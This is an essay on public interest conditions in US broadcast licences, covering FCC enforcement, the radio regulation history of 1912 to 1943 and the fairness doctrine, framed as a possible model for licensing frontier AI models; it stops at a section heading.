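# Public Interest Obligations on Broadcast Licences as a Model for Licensing AI

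## What a conditional licence is and how to tell whether a condition works

Public interest obligations are duties that a government attaches to a broadcasting licence, such as covering local affairs, making programmes for children or selling airtime to candidates for office. The United States has imposed them since the 1920s, and Canada and Britain have imposed them too. A broadcaster that neglects them can in principle lose its licence.

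Conditional licences have also come up in debates about artificial intelligence since 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was among those who asked for a government agency to license the most capable systems. The comparison with broadcasting attracts people because in both cases a few companies control a technology that affects everybody, and a licence the state can withdraw looks like a way to hold them to duties the market does not reward.

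Training produces an AI model by using software to adjust billions of numerical values until the model performs well on a very large body of examples. Deployment means putting the finished model to use, whether inside the company that made it or through release to customers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. A government could require permission before training, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do, or before deployment, when testers can examine it.

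### Permission on terms

A licence is official permission, given to particular people on stated terms, to do something the law otherwise forbids. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Permissioning and licensing*, defines a licence as its authorisation for work "which would otherwise be unlawful". Ruhl and Biber (2014), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, describe how the legislature writes the prohibition and an agency decides whom to exempt and on what terms.

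Most laws don't require permission in advance. Anyone may print a newspaper, and a court steps in only afterwards, if the paper libels somebody. A licence applicant must wait for approval, so an agency can stop an activity simply by not answering. This power is useful where the harm would be hard to undo, but it is also why some lawyers distrust licensing. The legal scholar Richard Epstein attacked it in the 1990s as an enormous state power. Ruhl and Biber reject most of his critique but agree that the power is vast and open to abuse. The OECD's draft principles on licensing, *Managing risks and incentivizing growth* (2025), warn that a badly designed licence can also keep newcomers out of a market, distort competition and hold back innovation.

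A licence condition is a duty, beyond obeying the general law, that the holder must meet to keep the licence. American broadcasting has conditions at three stages. Entry conditions apply before the activity starts. *The Public and Broadcasting* (2019), a manual for audiences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcast regulator since 1934, describes how they work. A company that wants to open a station first applies for a construction permit, and must show that it is qualified and that its signal will not cause objectionable interference to other stations. It usually has three years to build. It then certifies that it built what the permit described, and the FCC grants a licence for up to eight years.

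Continuing conditions apply while the licence runs. A station must identify its community's problems, cover them in its programmes, and publish a list of those programmes every quarter.

The next stage is renewal, the periodic decision on whether the holder keeps the licence. The U.S. Code's *Application for license* requires the FCC to renew if, over the past term, the station served the public interest, committed no serious violations, and committed no lesser violations that together amount to a pattern of abuse. At renewal, officials can judge the holder on its record instead of relying mostly on promises, as they do with a newcomer.

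If a licensee's record is bad, the FCC can fine it, revoke its licence, or impose other sanctions through the renewal procedure. The U.S. Code sets out the rules for fines in *47 USC 503* and for revocation in *Administrative sanctions*.

| Sanction | When the FCC can impose it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | After a breach | A wilful or repeated failure to comply substantially with the licence |
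| Added condition | At renewal | A station that fails the renewal test |
| Short renewal | At renewal | The same; the new term is shorter than the maximum |
| Non-renewal | At renewal | Notice, the opportunity for a hearing, and no mitigating factors that justify a lesser sanction |
| Revocation | During the term | A ground in the statute, such as knowingly false statements to the FCC, and a chance for the holder to answer at a hearing |

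The last two rows differ in that the FCC carries the burden of proof in a revocation hearing, while the station ordinarily carries it in a renewal hearing. A regulator that wants to remove a station therefore has a reason to wait for the renewal date, or to bring that date forward.

### The public trustee bargain

Conditions on a chemical plant exist to prevent accidents, but broadcast conditions also require the licence holder to provide a service. The usual justification is that the broadcaster receives in exchange the exclusive use of a frequency, which the government protects from interference. For most of the system's history, broadcasters paid the public nothing for that use. Since the 1990s Congress has required rival applicants for most new commercial licences to bid at auction, but it exempted the digital television licences that existing stations received to replace their analogue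 ones.

In return the station must serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase that Congress first applied to radio in 1927. Under this public trustee model, the broadcaster holds its frequency on behalf of the public. *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, which Current reprinted from a 1998 federal advisory report, includes a comparison made by the FCC's predecessor. It is as if a community owned a station and handed it to "the best man in sight" with the instruction "Manage this station in our interest." In *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation*, Brotman (2017) says the trustee acts for all the people whom the government has kept off the air.

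Licence conditions have force because the frequency is valuable, and a company will accept many instructions to keep something it could not replace. For the same reason, revoking the licence is an awkward sanction to use. It can close a business and leave listeners without a station, which is disproportionate to a breach such as a missing form. A regulator may therefore be slow to revoke a licence, but the threat alone may be enough to change what a broadcaster does.

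### Four tests for a condition

Four questions help distinguish a condition that binds from one that exists only on paper. Is the duty specific? Can anyone check whether the licence holder complies? Is there a sanction the regulator will actually use? Does someone outside both the regulator and the industry have the standing and the motive to enforce the duty? These questions are a practical guide, not a legal doctrine, and they do not address whether the duty was worth imposing.

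A small case from Mississippi involves all four. When the owner of WABG, an AM radio station in Greenwood, applied to renew its licence, FCC staff concluded that the station had apparently failed to produce its quarterly programme lists. On 1 April 2026 they announced a settlement under which the owner would pay $1,000 to the Treasury and adopt a compliance plan, and the FCC would renew the licence. The FCC's *Order on Reconsideration* (2026) records that the station missed the deadline for its next list, 10 April.

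The duty that WABG broke is very specific: a station must upload a list by the tenth day after the quarter ends. The duty behind it, to serve the public interest, is extremely vague. Brotman found that Congress never defined the phrase and that the FCC has consistently refused to adopt concrete standards for it. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the agency until January 2017, called it "a pretty malleable concept". A station accused of breaking such a vague duty can nearly always argue that it complied, and an official who dislikes the station can nearly always find fault. There is still a case for vagueness. The FCC has argued that Congress chose a loose phrase on purpose, so that the agency could keep up with a changing industry, and in 1940 the Supreme Court praised the standard as "a supple instrument for the exercise of discretion". Precise duties also have a weakness, since a list filed on time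 proves very little about the programmes.

The FCC can observe a station's paperwork far better than the service it provides. Anybody with a web browser could see that lists were missing from WABG's public file, and FCC staff treated the gap as a serious violation because, without the lists, neither the public nor the agency could review what the station had broadcast. But each list contains the programmes that the station itself believes were significant. The FCC manual describes fourteen items on the renewal form, on matters from foreign ownership to radiation exposure. Only one concerns the content of broadcasts, and it applies to children's television.

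FCC staff described WABG's violations as wilful and repeated, a pattern of abuse that had apparently lasted more than a full licence term. They still declined to open a hearing on whether to refuse renewal. That would have required a station run in an "exceedingly careless, inept and negligent manner" by an owner unable or unwilling to reform, and staff did not find that this was the case. Instead, they renewed the licence for one year. This penalty is mild but credible, because the owner must face another review in twelve months. Refusal is much rarer. Brotman writes that the FCC has historically granted renewals with few exceptions.

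The fourth question matters because a regulator can lose interest, and the industry has little reason to remind it. American law lets outsiders file a petition to deny, a formal request that the FCC refuse to grant or renew a licence. The petitioner must be a "party in interest" and must allege specific facts, backed by a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of them. If the petition raises a substantial and material question of fact, the FCC must hold a hearing. An outsider filed a petition to deny against WABG, but the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2026) shows that staff handled it as an informal objection, a lesser filing that anyone can make.

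Standing is of little use to people who have no reason to exercise it. Few listeners would gain enough from a better local station to justify paying a lawyer. A rival company that wanted the frequency would have good reason to pay one, but since 1996 U.S. law has barred the FCC from considering at renewal whether someone else would serve the public better. The agency may accept a rival's application only after it has denied the current holder's renewal.

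### Four outcomes

A condition is enforced when a licence holder who breaks it faces a real consequence. WABG's one-year renewal is an example, though it came late and may not be final. The owner asked the FCC to reconsider, and the agency's *Public Notice* (2026) listed that request as pending in June.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are steered towards the interests of the firms it regulates. A captured regulator might let stations decide for themselves what counts as a children's programme and then stop checking. The 1996 bar on comparing licence holders with rivals suited existing broadcasters very well, and *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, by the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, confirms that the new procedures made it harder to compete for an existing licence. But Congress wrote that rule, not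 the FCC, and a benefit to an industry is only a reason to suspect capture, which can't be proved without evidence that the regulator's decisions were steered.

A duty is hollowed out when it remains in law but no longer requires much of anyone. In the 1980s the FCC stopped requiring stations to keep programme logs, survey their communities and air minimum amounts of public affairs programming. It also shortened the licence renewal application so much that people called it a postcard. The duty to serve the public interest stayed in the statute throughout. The commissioners held that competition would serve audiences better than federal rules, so regulators can hollow out a duty through conviction, even when the industry has not captured them.

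The remaining outcome is political pressure, where officials use a licence as leverage over things they have no right to control. Often they use informal pressure, meaning hints, inquiries or delay, to get what the regulator could not lawfully order. In 2026 the FCC ordered early renewal reviews for eight stations owned by the ABC television network, none of them due before 2028. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) reports that the order came one day after President Trump called for the dismissal of Jimmy Kimmel, an ABC comedian who had mocked him. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, gave a different reason, possible racial discrimination in the diversity programmes of ABC's owner, Disney. On 25 November a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the reviews with a preliminary injunction, which means that she found ABC likely to win but has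 not yet decided the case. No station had formally lost anything by then. Yet according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), the network's lawyers told the court that ABC had already made several newsroom decisions under duress. One of its talk shows had stopped inviting political candidates in the months before the autumn elections.

A single obligation can have several of these outcomes over time, sometimes two at once. In the FCC's first decade, according to a former general counsel quoted by Brotman, the agency approved renewals in batches and practically rubber-stamped them. Half a century later, it introduced the postcard renewal form. In May 2026, it used the public interest standard to put a small station in Mississippi on a one-year licence. In November, after the ABC ruling, an FCC spokesperson promised to keep holding broadcasters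 "accountable to their public interest obligations".

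## How American radio licensing acquired a public interest test, 1912 to 1943

The American government licensed radio for fifteen years before it asked whether a station served the public. Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the Titanic sank, with ships and telegraph messages in mind. Anyone who transmitted across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor risked a $500 fine and the loss of the equipment. The Act, reprinted in Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting* (1984), also made stations give way to distress calls and kept private ones off the wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, which the government used. The secretary could not refuse a licence to a qualified American applicant. Krasnow and Goodman write in *The "Public Interest" Standard* (1998) that Congress assumed there would be room for everyone who wanted a station.

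### A licence anyone could have

That assumption held until broadcasting began. Westinghouse opened KDKA in Pittsburgh in November 1920. Fewer than 50 stations had joined it by the end of 1921, but a year later there were more than 500. At first they all shared two or three wavelengths. Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, tried to keep order by refusing some licences and by telling stations when and on what frequency to transmit, but two courts then ruled that the law did not let him do this.

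The first case, *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc* (1923), concerned a wireless telegraph company. Hoover said that he could find no wavelength for the company that would not interfere with government and private stations, and that the decision was his to make in any case. The appeals court held that he had to license every qualified applicant, and that his discretion was limited to choosing the wavelength that would cause the least interference. According to a summary of the case, the judges relied on the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, who had described the granting of licences as "compulsory".

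Hoover used the discretion he still had to open 96 channels to broadcasters and assign each station to one of them. By November 1925 there were almost 600 stations, every channel had at least one, and another 175 applicants were waiting. Hoover stopped granting licences. In December the Zenith Radio Corporation, whose Chicago station had been allowed only two hours a week, moved without permission to a frequency that Hoover had left to Canada. The government prosecuted Zenith, but in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), a federal judge in Illinois ruled that the 1912 Act gave the secretary no authority to impose such restrictions.

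Hoover asked the Justice Department what powers he had left. William Donovan, the acting attorney general, answered on 8 July 1926 that a broadcaster needed a licence, but that Hoover could not use it to limit a station's power, fix its hours or set an expiry date. He also could not hold a station to one wavelength, because the Act let it use others. The next day Hoover gave up and asked the stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations went on the air by the following February, and existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they pleased, until "nobody could be heard," as Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in the Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943).

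### A phrase from railway law

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, which created a five-member Federal Radio Commission. The commission could grant a broadcasting licence for up to three years if it found that this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Applicants had to waive in writing any claim to own a frequency. The commission could prescribe "the nature of the service" that each class of station gave, but section 29 denied it any power of censorship and barred it from imposing conditions that interfered with free speech. Congress left the commission to work out how to assess a station's service without judging what people said on the air.

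Senator Clarence Dill, one of the Act's two main authors, later recalled that the drafters were stuck for a standard until a young lawyer on loan from the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, suggested the public interest wording. Dill thought it "sounded pretty good". Krasnow and Goodman trace the words to an Illinois railway statute of 1887 and to the federal Transportation Act of 1920. Under the 1920 Act, a railway needed a certificate of convenience and necessity before it built a new line, and officials could estimate the traffic to decide whether the line was worth having. Radio officials had no comparable figure for judging the value of broadcasting a sermon or a dance band.

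The idea slightly predated the wording. At an industry conference in 1925, Hoover had called the ether "a public medium" whose use "must be for public benefit". The delegates liked the principle but could not agree on how to define it.

Congress left the public interest standard open partly because the courts had read the 1912 Act so narrowly that Hoover could not write new rules. When broadcasters complained in 1928 that the standard was too vague to be constitutional, the commission replied that one phrase had to cover ships, aircraft and amateurs as well as broadcasters. It added that courts had upheld other loose phrases, such as "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court rejected the vagueness argument again in 1943.

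The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the radio commission with the FCC, a permanent agency that also regulated telephones and telegraphs. In 1926 President Coolidge had opposed even a standing radio commission, preferring a board that would meet only when it had licences to decide. The 1934 Act kept the public interest test and re-enacted the ban on censorship as section 326. It also let the FCC decide whether to license companies that courts had found guilty of monopolising radio. The 1927 Act had required the commission to refuse them.

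### Choosing among stations

The radio commission began with more stations than the band could hold. In 1928, its General Order 32 called on 164 of them to show why they should stay on the air, and it heard their cases over two weeks in July. Kahn reports that 62 broadcasters disappeared as a result. Others lost power, merged or received probationary renewals, and fewer than half of the 164 were unaffected. American licensing therefore started with hearings on whether stations should stay on the air, and the FCC's habit of approving renewals in batches came later.

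That August, the commission explained that because there were too few channels, it would compare stations with one another, and those that gave the least service "must be sacrificed for those who give the most". It disliked stations that mainly played phonograph records, because people in cities could buy the records, and stations whose owners used their airtime to abuse local rivals. It also preferred having "a few less broadcasters" to letting interference spoil reception.

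In March 1928 Congress added a geographical test through the Davis Amendment, which required equal radio service in each of five zones, although the population and existing stations were spread very unevenly. The commission responded that November with General Order 40, which rearranged the whole band and required most stations to change frequency. It reserved forty clear channels, eight for each zone, on which a single powerful station could broadcast at night without interference. The remaining stations went onto regional and local channels, where many had to share hours, reduce their power or close at sunset.

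Large commercial stations gained most from General Order 40, and many of them belonged to or took programmes from the new national networks. Colleges, churches, trade unions and small businesses tended to get poorer frequency assignments. The engineering argument for this was that only a powerful station on an uncrowded channel could reach distant farms. But the advantage lasted, and by the end of 1938, according to the Supreme Court, stations affiliated with the national networks used more than 97 per cent of the country's night-time broadcasting power. Part of that concentration arose after the order, as the networks signed up stations that were already strong.

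Network affiliation did not always protect a station. Illinois had more than its quota of radio service and Indiana had less, so the commission gave a Chicago frequency to WJKS, a station in Gary, Indiana. Two stations that had shared the frequency lost their licences. One was religious, but the other, WIBO, was an affiliate of the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), the largest network. In 1933 the Supreme Court upheld the decision and agreed that the commission could consider the stations' programmes.

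The commission described what it wanted stations to broadcast in its Great Lakes statement of 1929, which arose from a dispute among three stations in the Chicago area. A good station would meet the tastes and needs "of all substantial groups" with a varied schedule that included music, religion, education, news, weather and market reports. The commission called a station that existed to promote one creed or cause a "propaganda station", but said it did not mean the term as an insult. The airwaves did not have room for every school of thought to have its own station, so existing propaganda stations could usually continue only in "less desirable positions".

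The commission recognised that advertisers also had private purposes, but advertising paid for broadcasting, so the commission proposed to limit the amount and character of commercials. A station funded by advertising could therefore count as a general public service, while one that a church ran to spread its beliefs could not. An appeals court sent part of the Great Lakes case back to the commission but let it keep using programming as a main criterion.

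### Brinkley and Shuler

Two refusals to renew a licence tested the limits of the commission's power. The first concerned John Brinkley, who owned KFKB in Milford, Kansas, and was famous for transplanting goat glands into men. Three times a day, in a programme called the "Medical Question Box", he answered listeners' letters about their illnesses, usually prescribing medicines from his own supply house. In 1930 the commission refused to renew KFKB's licence. It found that Brinkley endangered public health by diagnosing patients he had never seen, and that he ran the station for his own benefit.

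Brinkley argued that this was censorship. The appeals court replied in 1931 that the commission had not examined any broadcast before it went out and had only exercised its "undoubted right to take note of appellant's past conduct". On this reading, section 29 stopped officials from cutting a script but let them close a station over what it had already broadcast.

The second case, which had much less to do with safety, concerned KGEF, a station run by Trinity Methodist Church in Los Angeles. Its pastor, Robert Shuler, used the station to attack Jews, the Roman Catholic Church, local law enforcement officials and many others, and the commission refused to renew its licence. In 1932 the appeals court accepted that a citizen may say what he likes in the first instance, but held that he is responsible for any abuse of that right. It ruled that refusing a licence to someone who had used it for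 "defamatory and untrue matter" was regulation of interstate commerce and did not violate the First Amendment.

A year earlier, in *Near v. Minnesota*, the Supreme Court had stopped a state from closing a newspaper that published antisemitic attacks on city officials. Shuler relied on that decision and lost. People he had defamed could have sued him, as they could have sued a newspaper. The licence gave the government another penalty, which it could impose without proving each statement false in a libel trial. Officials could also act against a broadcaster under general law, without using his broadcasting licence. The Kansas medical board took away Brinkley's right to practise medicine in the same year that he lost his station.

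After the refusal, Brinkley opened a new station across the border in Mexico. NAB Reports, the broadcasters' trade newsletter, quoted a US official who complained that it was spoiling reception of American stations. The official also approved of the commission's decisions against Brinkley, Shuler and Norman Baker, an Iowa broadcaster who advertised a cancer cure.

Krasnow and Goodman find that the FCC used its powers over programming cautiously in the 1930s and early 1940s, except when it forced most of the remaining propaganda stations off the air. The cases still gave it a precedent for judging speech when licences came up for renewal, the stage at which the FCC threatened ABC in 2026.

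### Rules for the networks

In 1938 the FCC extended its scrutiny from individual stations to the networks that supplied their programmes, and its investigation heard 96 witnesses over 73 days. NBC ran two national networks, and the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) and the smaller Mutual Broadcasting System ran one each. About half of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliates. A station signed an affiliation contract to receive popular programmes and a share of national advertising, but the standard terms gave the network a great deal of control over the station's schedule.

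In the autumn of 1939 the Mutual network had exclusive rights to the World Series and offered the games to NBC and CBS affiliates in towns that had no other station. NBC and CBS invoked their contracts to block the broadcasts, and thousands of people could not hear the games. The FCC used this example in its report of May 1941, which came with a set of rules.

| What the networks did | What the FCC required |
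|---|---|
| Barred affiliates from carrying another network's programmes | No such restriction |
| Agreed not to offer a programme to a rival station even if their affiliate had rejected it | The affiliate could have first call, but could not block others |
| Bound stations for five years | Two years at most |
| Could claim much or all of a station's day at 28 days' notice | At least 56 days' notice, and no more than three hours in each of four parts of the day |
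| Made a station justify rejecting a programme | A station could reject anything it reasonably believed unsuitable |
| Penalised stations that sold other national advertising more cheaply | Stations set their own rates |
| Owned two stations covering much the same area | One station per area |

An eighth rule would have denied a licence to any affiliate of a company that ran two overlapping networks, as NBC did. The FCC suspended this rule indefinitely before the case reached the Supreme Court.

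The 1934 Act did not give the FCC explicit power over network contracts, so the agency announced that it would refuse a licence to any station that signed a contract it had forbidden. NBC and CBS sued, arguing that the FCC was meant to prevent interference and had no authority to rewrite commercial agreements.

The Supreme Court ruled for the FCC in May 1943, five to two according to Ballotpedia's *National Broadcasting Co., Inc. et al. v. United States et al*. Frankfurter wrote that the agency was more than a traffic officer for the airwaves, because Congress had also given it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". He reasoned that officials had to choose among applicants, and could not do so on technical grounds alone if two were equally competent.

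Frankfurter answered the free speech objection with the scarcity rationale. He reasoned that radio "inherently is not available to all", so the government must turn some speakers away, and doing so under a valid standard does not violate their rights. But he added that Congress had not authorised the FCC to choose applicants for their political, economic or social views, and that if the agency tried to do so, the question would be "wholly different". He did not discuss Shuler, whose statements had led the radio commission to refuse him a licence.

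In dissent, Justice Frank Murphy agreed that the networks might need regulation but thought Congress should say so plainly, because the FCC was using its power over individual licences to restructure an industry. Three years earlier the Court had held that the agency had "no supervisory control of the programs, of business management or of policy". Murphy also warned that events in Europe had shown how readily radio could become a weapon of authority.

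*National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, describes the ruling as the cornerstone of later rules on fairness and equal time. It calls the 1941 rules content-based, which is misleading because they dealt with who could decide what a station broadcast, and an official could apply them without listening to any programmes.

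The rules on network contracts were much easier to enforce than the Great Lakes ideal of a well-rounded schedule, because the FCC could ask to see a contract and check whether it ran for more than two years. A station could comply by striking out a clause, so the agency had no need to close anyone down, and many stations had reason to welcome a rule that gave them more control over their airtime. Mutual also had a strong interest in seeing the rules enforced. It had asked the FCC to amend two of them, and it joined the government's side in the Supreme Court. NBC and CBS could not ignore the FCC, because together they held licences for 18 stations, among the most powerful in the country.

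NBC sold the weaker of its two networks in 1943, although the rule against owning both was still suspended. The buyer renamed it the American Broadcasting Company (ABC). The FCC was more cautious about the 18 stations the networks owned. It said it might have barred networks from owning stations if the question had been new, but it had tolerated the arrangement for so long that it considered a break-up too drastic.

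### Whether radio needed licensing at all

Frankfurter's history of the 1920s became the official one. He wrote that the spectrum could not hold everybody, that chaos followed when control lapsed, and that Congress therefore had to act. Much of the record supports him. Every channel was full months before the Zenith ruling. Hoover had been asking for a new law since the early 1920s, when he published "The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation" in the magazine Radio Broadcast. By the end of 1926, broadcasters and listeners were demanding regulation.

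The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). Land and labour are scarce too, he argued, but buyers compete for land on price, and no federal commission decides which farmer would best serve the public. Farming would also be chaotic if anyone could plant crops in any field, and the remedy would be to establish who owned each field. Coase thought the government could similarly define exclusive rights to radio frequencies, let the holders sell them, and leave the courts to deal with infringements.

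Thomas Hazlett, in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), went further, arguing that such rights were already emerging. Hoover's department had generally respected the claim of the station that used a frequency first, and buyers paid for stations on the understanding that the wavelength came with them. In November 1926 an Illinois court protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer that had moved too close to its frequency. Hazlett also stresses that Hoover stopped enforcing his assignments rather than appeal the Zenith ruling. In Hazlett's account, Congress then chose licensing because it suited the people with influence. Established broadcasters got free frequencies and protection from newcomers, and politicians gained power over the new medium.

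Some of the documents in Kahn's collection fit this account. In a joint resolution of 8 December 1926, three weeks after the Illinois decision, Congress required broadcasters to waive any claim to a wavelength. The decision can't have prompted the waiver, because congressional negotiators had proposed it on 3 July, before Donovan's opinion and the worst of the interference. Legislators were therefore trying to rule out private ownership before the chaos that supposedly made licensing necessary. The shortage of channels was also partly a choice. The industry's conference in November 1925 opposed widening the broadcast band, and the radio commission kept the same limits in 1928.

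The case for property rights has a practical weakness. Radio signals travel much further at night, so a station could disturb listeners several states away, but a judge in Chicago could bind only the parties in his court. Transmitters also drifted off their assigned frequencies, and in 1928 the commission still tolerated an error of 500 cycles per second, which it called very lenient. Coase himself accepted that regulation might work better than private bargaining where interference affected many people. The auctions that Congress introduced in the 1990s show that a government can sell exclusive use of a frequency and still control interference, but by then equipment was far better.

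Licensing may have been the only workable way to prevent interference in 1927, but that does not explain why licences had to carry conditions about programmes. A rule that keeps two stations apart works equally well whatever they broadcast. Frankfurter argued that officials who must choose among applicants need some standard for choosing. Coase replied that they could accept the highest bid, and later critics of the scarcity rationale have built on his argument.

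The historian Robert McChesney objected to the outcome for a different reason. He thinks the public never really chose a commercial system, and his *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993) describes a campaign against it by educators, churches, unions and others. The number of college stations fell by more than half between 1927 and 1930, while the commission moved many of them to worse frequencies and hours. In 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed an amendment reserving a quarter of all channels for non-profit stations. Broadcasters lobbied hard against it, and the Senate rejected it 42 to 23. Congress instead asked the new FCC to study the idea, and in January 1935 the agency advised against it.

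Part of that decline happened because many colleges would not pay for proper equipment or a full schedule, and most listeners preferred the networks' entertainment. But a station with two daytime hours on a shared channel had little chance of attracting listeners or donors, so its unpopularity is weak evidence that the commission had judged it correctly. Hazlett and McChesney agree that commercial broadcasters came out ahead, but they would have changed the system in opposite directions. Under property rights, a church could have kept its frequency whatever officials thought of its sermons, though it might have sold to a richer buyer. Reserving a quarter of the band for non-profit groups would have kept commercial buyers out of that part, but the FCC would still have decided which groups got the channels.

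Senator Dill considered the danger of capture while the 1927 Act was before the Senate. He told his colleagues that monopolies could gain control of radio only "by the commission becoming servile to them", and he was unwilling to assume that it would.

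## The fairness doctrine from adoption to repeal, 1941 to 1987

In January 1941, the FCC told station owners to keep their own opinions off the air, concluding that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate." The case concerned WAAB, a Boston station that belonged to the Yankee Network. Mayflower Broadcasting had applied for WAAB's frequency. *Restoring Historical Understandings of the "Public Interest" Standard of American Broadcasting* (Lefevre-Gonzalez, 2013) describes how the FCC discovered that WAAB had sometimes endorsed candidates and taken sides in public controversies. Mayflower could not show that it had the money to run a station, so Yankee kept its licence, but only on condition that it gave up editorials.

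The radio commission had reasoned similarly about propaganda stations in 1929. But the Mayflower decision applied to every owner, and it removed owners' opinions from the air without adding anyone else's. Louis Caldwell, a former general counsel of the radio commission, urged the FCC to drop the ban because it was probably a prior restraint, meaning a prohibition on speech before anyone has spoken. In 1949 the FCC let owners broadcast their opinions as long as they gave airtime to other people's, an arrangement that became known as the fairness doctrine.

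### Two duties and two stricter rules

The doctrine imposed two duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A station had to give adequate coverage to public issues, and that coverage had to be fair, meaning it accurately reflected the opposing views. The station had to carry the other side free if no sponsor would pay for it, and had to find or make a programme itself if nobody offered a suitable one.

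The fairness doctrine applied to a station's output as a whole, so a documentary could be one-sided if the station covered the other side at another time. Owners chose the speakers and the format, and they did not have to give each side equal time. Only candidates for office could claim equal time, under a separate law. The FCC asked whether the owner had acted reasonably and in good faith.

In 1959 Congress amended the Communications Act to exempt news programmes from the candidates' rule. It added that the exemption did not relieve stations of their obligation to allow "reasonable opportunity for the discussion of conflicting views". The wording could mean that Congress had made the doctrine law or had merely acknowledged an FCC policy. Nobody needed to settle the point until the FCC wanted to abandon the doctrine in the 1980s.

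The FCC added two rules in 1967 with more precise requirements. The personal attack rule applied when someone discussing a controversial issue attacked the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group. The station had a week to tell the target about the broadcast, send a script, tape or accurate summary, and offer a chance to reply on the air. The rule exempted news programmes, attacks on foreigners and attacks by candidates on one another. The political editorial rule gave a station 24 hours to notify the candidates it had opposed, or the rivals of one it had endorsed, and offer them air time to respond. Under both rules the station lost its usual freedom to choose who would present the other side.

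### Red Lion

The principle behind the personal attack rule had already reached the courts in a case involving WGCB, a small Pennsylvania radio station owned by the Red Lion Broadcasting Company. On 27 November 1964 WGCB carried a fifteen-minute programme in which Billy James Hargis, a conservative preacher, attacked the journalist Fred Cook. Cook had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president that year. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making a false charge, and that Cook had then worked for a magazine that championed communist causes. Cook asked for free time to reply and the station refused. The FCC ruled that WGCB had to give him the time whether or not he would pay for it.

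The Supreme Court heard Red Lion's appeal together with a challenge to the 1967 rules by an association of news directors. In June 1969 it unanimously upheld both the order and the rules. Justice Byron White's opinion extended the scarcity rationale, which the Court had accepted in 1943. He reasoned that the government could have made owners share their frequencies by the day or the week, so it could also require the milder form of sharing Cook had asked for. White called the rights of viewers and listeners "paramount", a conclusion lawyers have criticised ever since.

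The broadcasters had also argued that the doctrine would backfire, because owners would avoid controversy if every controversial programme might oblige them to give away airtime. White agreed that this would be serious but called the danger "at best speculative", noting that the networks did not say they intended to cut back. He added that the FCC could insist on coverage if stations became timid, and that the Court could reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced discussion. Both assurances depended on how the FCC ran the system day to day.

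### From a listener's letter to a ruling

The FCC waited for complaints about fairness rather than monitoring programmes. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) describes how the agency handled them. Staff filed about half of all letters without a reply, because they were too general, cranky, or copies of letters to stations. About half of the remaining writers received a five-page form explaining what a valid complaint required, and most of them never wrote back. Complainants had to name the station, the date and the time, summarise the views it had broadcast, and show that the issue was both controversial and important. They also had to give grounds for believing that the station had not aired contrasting views anywhere in its schedule, which only a regular viewer or listener could do.

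If staff did not dismiss a complaint at the outset, they asked the station to respond, allowed the complainant to answer, gave the station a final reply, and ruled on the written submissions. The loser could appeal to the commissioners and then to the courts, but the commissioners upheld their staff in all 18 fairness cases that reached them from 1979 to 1981.

Ed Armstrong, an engineer, got further than most complainants. In September 1979 CBS broadcast a ten-minute report on motorcycle safety, and Armstrong complained on behalf of a motorcyclists' organisation that it was unfair to opponents of compulsory helmets. CBS replied that helmets were only part of the larger issue of motorcycle safety, and that the issue was not controversial. The FCC counted thirty seconds of interviews in favour of helmets and fifteen seconds against, and decided, nineteen months after the broadcast, that CBS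 had not acted unreasonably.

Complaints could be resolved faster. In the spring of 1980 KKHI, a San Francisco radio station, ran 135 advertisements for a ballot measure on rent control and apparently nothing against it. The FCC sent the station a complaint on 9 May and rejected its first explanation two weeks later. By 28 May KKHI had given the measure's opponents 42 free advertisements, which satisfied them. The issue was clear, the imbalance was easy to count, and the vote set a deadline.

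KKHI was one of very few stations that had to answer at all. Rowan reports these figures, the first row from a study by Steven Simmons:

| Period | Fairness complaints counted | Stations asked to respond | Findings against stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 1973 to 1976 | 49,801 | About 200 | About 50 |
| Fiscal year 1980 | 10,301 | 28 | 6 |
| 1981 | 5,932 | Not reported | 3 |

All three findings in 1981 concerned stations that had not properly identified who paid for a programme or advertisement, and none was based on imbalance alone.

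These totals make the FCC look even less responsive than it was, because 80 to 90 per cent of the complaints were telephone calls. Only 1,000 to 2,000 people wrote letters in an election year. The D.C. Circuit (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington that reviews most FCC decisions, cited a much lower total of about 2,400 complaints for fiscal year 1973. The FCC sent 94 of these, or four per cent, to stations. The court's total probably left out most of the calls. Still, a letter-writer's chance of winning was well under one in a hundred by 1980.

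Milton Gross, the official in charge of fairness complaints, told Rowan, "Of course we make it tough." The FCC explained on its form that if stations had to defend themselves against every complaint, they might choose bland programmes to avoid trouble. The agency was therefore limiting enforcement to prevent an effect that the Supreme Court had called speculative.

When the FCC ruled against a station in a fairness case, it usually sent a letter of admonition or asked the station to explain how it would restore balance. The FCC could fine a station for breaking the personal attack rule, but it never fined one for breaching the general doctrine.

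### The station that lost its licence

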